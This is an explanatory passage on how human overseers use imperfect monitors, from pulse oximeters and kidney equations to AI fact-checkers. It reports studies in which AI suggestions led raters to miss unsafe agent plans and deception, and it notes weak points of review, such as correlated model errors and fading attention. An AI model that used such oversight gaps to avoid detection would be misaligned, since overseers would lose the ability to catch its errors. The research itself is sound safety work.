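American kidney specialists faced a related dispute over an equation that estimates kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The 2009 version multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. This would raise an estimate of 18 to 20.9, just above the 20 to which a patient's estimate must fall before they can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant in the United States. In 2021, a task force of two national kidney organizations recommended a new equation that does not use race.

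After race was removed from the equation, its error still differed by group. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), who developed the new equation, found that the old one overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in Black patients and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 units in Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. Equations that left out race but added a second blood marker, cystatin C, were more accurate and had smaller differences between the groups.

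The kidney case supports better measurement over a racial adjustment, but it is an imperfect precedent for oximeters. The kidney adjustment made Black patients look healthier and could delay their care, whereas a higher oximeter threshold for them would bring help sooner. Leaving race out changed the kidney equation, but oximeters have never used race, so leaving it out would not stop them from missing low oxygen levels.

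## Changing what the overseer sees and checks

Recalibration can't fix every monitor. If a monitor remains less accurate for a group or kind of task, hospitals and companies can still change what the overseer sees and when she has to check for herself.

### Judging before seeing the monitor's output

An overseer who commits to her own judgment before seeing the monitor's can compare the two. Committing first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think a case through before they accept an answer. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), such steps come from fields like medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists and rules requiring doctors to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

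*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that forcing functions reduced over-reliance on an AI system significantly more than explanations of its recommendations. But people tended to trust and like a system less when it made them perform better, and they often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome. The benefit also went mostly to participants with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people with a lower need for cognition are more likely to over-rely, so forcing functions may be least effective for the overseers who most need them.

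Judging first also requires evidence other than the monitor's output. A nurse can't see oxygen saturation, but she can count breaths and ask whether the patient feels short of breath. In the earlier example, she acted on 95% of alarms and on 10% of the problems the oximeter missed, which left a gap of 13.5 points between skin tones. If judging first raised the 10% to 40%, the gap would shrink to 8.7 points. She would probably also examine more patients who turn out to be healthy.

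A monitor can still influence people who have already made a judgment without it. The pathologists who estimated tumor cells without the software, weeks before they saw its numbers, still gave those numbers nearly as much weight as their own. A hospital could therefore record the nurse's first judgment and require a check whenever it conflicts with the monitor, even if she later changes her mind.

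### Showing evidence without a verdict

An interface can leave out the monitor's verdict and show only the evidence for it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They studied amplified oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise AI systems that may outperform them. Paid online raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. A separate AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict.

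The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. One group of raters worked without its help, and nine other groups saw different parts of its output. Seeing search results and quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker's verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the search results and quotations and 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

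Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did better still when the verdict was right, at 84% to 86%. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters. Another group saw an argument for each verdict, which neither helped nor harmed them. Jain and colleagues suggest that these raters may have ignored the arguments.

The advantage of showing only evidence didn't last. By a later round, the raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the full output with verdict and confidence now lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences. A company that tests an interface on new staff may therefore have to test it again a few months later.

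*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to tasks such as spotting deception and dangerous plans by AI agents. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions. They tested two kinds of help. In the first, raters saw up to three likely answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence to discourage raters from deferring to its top answer. In the second, Gemini split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

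| Help | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Unsafe plans missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36–37% | 10.3% |
| Suggested answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | 18.8% |
| Smaller questions | 64.5% | 21.8% | 15.1% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but raters with suggested answers missed unsafe plans nearly twice as often as those without help. Hiding the model's preferred suggestion didn't solve the problem. When that suggestion was wrong and another was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of deception tests. Splitting questions into smaller ones often left people little to add, since Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions on one set.

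The results also varied by task. With either kind of help, accuracy was more than 30 points higher on questions about bias and fairness, but with suggested answers it was 26.3 points lower on a set of factual questions. The assistants couldn't search the web, which may explain part of that drop. Shi, Christ and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't show that the help caused these differences.

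### Showing reliability for this kind of case

A monitor's maker may publish one overall error rate, but an overseer can learn little from it about the patient in front of her. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, she had no reason to check anyone based on that rate, even though checking the smaller group was worthwhile. The screen could instead show that about 1 in 65 "fine" readings is wrong for patients like this one, compared with 1 in 150 for others.

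These figures would have to come from an audit of each group. The monitor's own confidence can be a poor substitute, as it was in Xu and colleagues' deception tests.

Even an accurate figure may not change what people do. Some of the DeepMind raters saw only the fact-checker's verdict and its confidence, which was low for all 280 sentences and fairly well calibrated. They still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong. A measured error rate for a group might work better than a confidence score because it would give the overseer a specific reason to check, but none of these experiments tested that.

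### Why a well-calibrated score can still mislead

A score can be right on average and still mislead someone who combines it with her own judgment. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a rational person becomes more willing to act as either the score or her own suspicion rises. They prove that in some situations, no one who behaves this way can make the best decisions, even if the score is perfectly calibrated.

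In an invented example, a monitor estimates each of 200 patients' risk of a serious problem as either 30% or 50%. A nurse has already formed her own low or high suspicion about each patient.

| Nurse's suspicion | Patients scored 30% | Patients scored 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 of 80 have the problem (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| High | 14 of 20 (70%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| All | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

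The bottom row shows perfect calibration, but at either level of suspicion, the patients with the higher score have a lower risk. If a blood test is worthwhile above a 15% risk, the nurse should test everyone except the 20 patients with low suspicion and a score of 50%. A nurse who takes a higher score more seriously would never choose that rule.

The remedy is to ask for the user's confidence first and then calibrate the score separately for each level of confidence. This is multicalibration, with levels of the user's confidence as the groups. In the example, the four sets of patients would get scores of 20%, 10%, 70% and 60%, and a higher score would again mean more danger. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that this calibration is enough for a rational user to make the best possible decisions. If small reversals remain, the loss is at most proportional to their size.

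Two years later, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested the idea on 703 people with a card game in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. In each of 24 rounds, the computer drew a card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 of the cards, guessed the color of the drawn card and stated their confidence. They then saw an AI system's estimate of the chance that it was red and could change their guess.

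The estimates were well calibrated for three groups of participants, but the researchers controlled how well they fitted the players' own confidence by choosing which cards each group saw. They measured the fit by the worst reversal, which is the largest drop in the true chance of red when neither the player's confidence nor the estimate falls. The worst reversal is 10 points in the nurse's example. In the game, it was 20 points for the group with the worst fit and 6 and 10 points for the other two. Among players whose first guess was wrong, those in the two better-fitting groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-fitting group.

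Recalibration helped much less. A fourth group saw cards chosen in the same way as the worst group's, but with estimates the researchers had corrected using data from another 302 people. The worst reversal shrank from 20 points to 12, but the share of best final guesses rose by only about 2 points. The evidence for even that gain was weak among players whose first guess was wrong.

A hospital would need far more data than the game did. To correct for two patient groups and four levels of a nurse's confidence, it would have to calibrate separately for eight sets of cases, each with known outcomes.

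### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

In the working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues examined how professionals combine a score with their own judgment. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the chance of various conditions from chest X-rays, with or without an AI system's estimates and with or without the patient's clinical history. Five chest specialists supplied the reference standard.

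The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists adjusted their assessments toward the estimates, and their accuracy rose when the system was very confident and fell when it was uncertain. Clinical history, which the system didn't have, did improve their accuracy.

The researchers explain this result with a formula for how a person updates her estimate:

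log odds after seeing the AI estimate = b × evidence in the AI estimate + d × log odds before

An ideal reasoner gives the AI system's evidence (b) and her own judgment (d) a weight of 1 each, and counts only the part of the AI system's evidence that is new to her. The radiologists gave the AI estimate too little weight relative to their own judgment (b was less than d). They also treated it as entirely new evidence, although they and the AI system had looked at the same X-ray.

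For example, suppose 20% of similar patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a clear image and puts the risk at 10%, and the AI system gives 10% for the same reason. Its estimate adds no new information, so she should stay at 10%. If she treats it as an independent opinion, she divides the system's odds of 1/9 by the starting odds of 1/4 to get 4/9. She then multiplies her own odds of 1/9 by that ratio, which lowers her estimate to 4.7%. If she gave the system's estimate half weight, she would end up at 6.9%. Giving the system too little weight can therefore reduce the harm from counting the same evidence twice.

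Before they started, the radiologists saw 50 sample cases and the AI system's accuracy for various conditions. They all received this material, so the experiment can't show whether it helped, but they still didn't combine the two sources well.

### Assigning each case to a person or a machine

If people are bad at combining a monitor's output with their own judgment, it may be better to let one or the other decide. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign their cases, weighing diagnostic errors against the cost of radiologists' time. Under that assignment, most cases went either to the AI system alone or to a radiologist who didn't see its estimate. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with AI help.

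The DeepMind study put a simple version into practice. The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided raters. When people took over the 280 sentences on which its confidence was low, accuracy rose to 89.3%. The gain depends on how many cases people take over and how much better they are on those cases:

gain = 14.6% of sentences × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 1.6 points

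When these raters also saw search results and quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

Confidence doesn't always show whether a person or a model should decide a case. In the safety tests by Shi, Christ and colleagues, unaided people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions. Assigning each question to whichever would answer it correctly would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of test set, confidence measure and human-model pairing, and picked the best assignment rule for each after seeing the results. Even so, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the human or the model alone, whichever was better. In a similar test, Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points over their AI model.

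A rule based on confidence also fails to send people the mistakes the monitor makes with the most confidence. Where an audit has found that a monitor is weak, a company could instead assign cases by group or task, for example by sending every message in Igbo to moderators who speak it. This would help only if the moderators were more accurate than the monitor on those messages. Shi, Christ and colleagues found that people corrected the models relatively often on deception, while the models corrected people more on bias and fairness, so the right assignment may differ by task.

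### Requiring an independent check

Another option is to require a separate test wherever the monitor is known to be weak, regardless of the overseer's judgment. For an oximeter, this could mean taking an arterial blood sample when a patient with dark skin has a normal reading. Sampling all such patients would find every case of low oxygen that the oximeter missed, but it would also put many patients with normal oxygen levels through an unnecessary needle puncture.

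A narrower rule could find most of the misses. Take the earlier oximeter that reads 1.5 points too high on darker skin. If staff drew blood for readings above the 94% threshold and up to 96%, they would find 71% of the misses at a true saturation of 91%, cutting the miss rate from 27.4% to 8.1%. They would test 19% of patients with a healthy saturation of 96%, compared with 92% if every "fine" reading required a test. This resembles raising the threshold, except that a reading of 95% leads to a blood test before anyone changes the treatment. The hospital studies did not test such a rule, so its effect on patients is unknown.

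For an AI agent, the equivalent check is to read the whole transcript. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude read the transcripts of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The error typically entered 18% of the way through a run, long before the failure became visible. In 72% of the runs, something in the transcript contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A reviewer who read only the end of a transcript would often miss where the error entered.

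This supports full reading, but Claude had the information that every run had failed. An overseer has to find the failures among many successful runs, and the study doesn't show how many false alarms that would produce. Wang and colleagues left out seven transcripts over 200,000 characters long, because neither people nor models read so much in one pass. A forced check may be hardest to carry out on transcripts this long.

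A second AI model would read faster than a person but might make the same mistakes as the first. In the safety tests, the correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and people's. Human reviewers may lose attention because most of their checks will find nothing. Checking all 87 "fine" readings from the smaller group in the earlier example would reveal only one or two misses. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands after a long series of harmless ones. Planting known problems among the cases would show whether reviewers still notice them.

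### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to over-rely on a system's output.

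Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. They start on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which in the original Act include medical devices. An ordinary oximeter with a look-up table probably isn't an AI system under the Act, and a program that reviews ordinary code usually isn't high-risk.

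Article 14 doesn't specify how aware an overseer must be or how to test that awareness. It sets no limit on how often overseers may accept wrong output, and it doesn't require tests with planted errors. Awareness alone may achieve little, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed wrong advice. The article requires an independent check only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face. Two people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

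Article 13 requires suppliers to give a system's accuracy for specific groups of people in its instructions, but only "when appropriate". An overseer could therefore have full authority to override a monitor without knowing for which patients she should override it.
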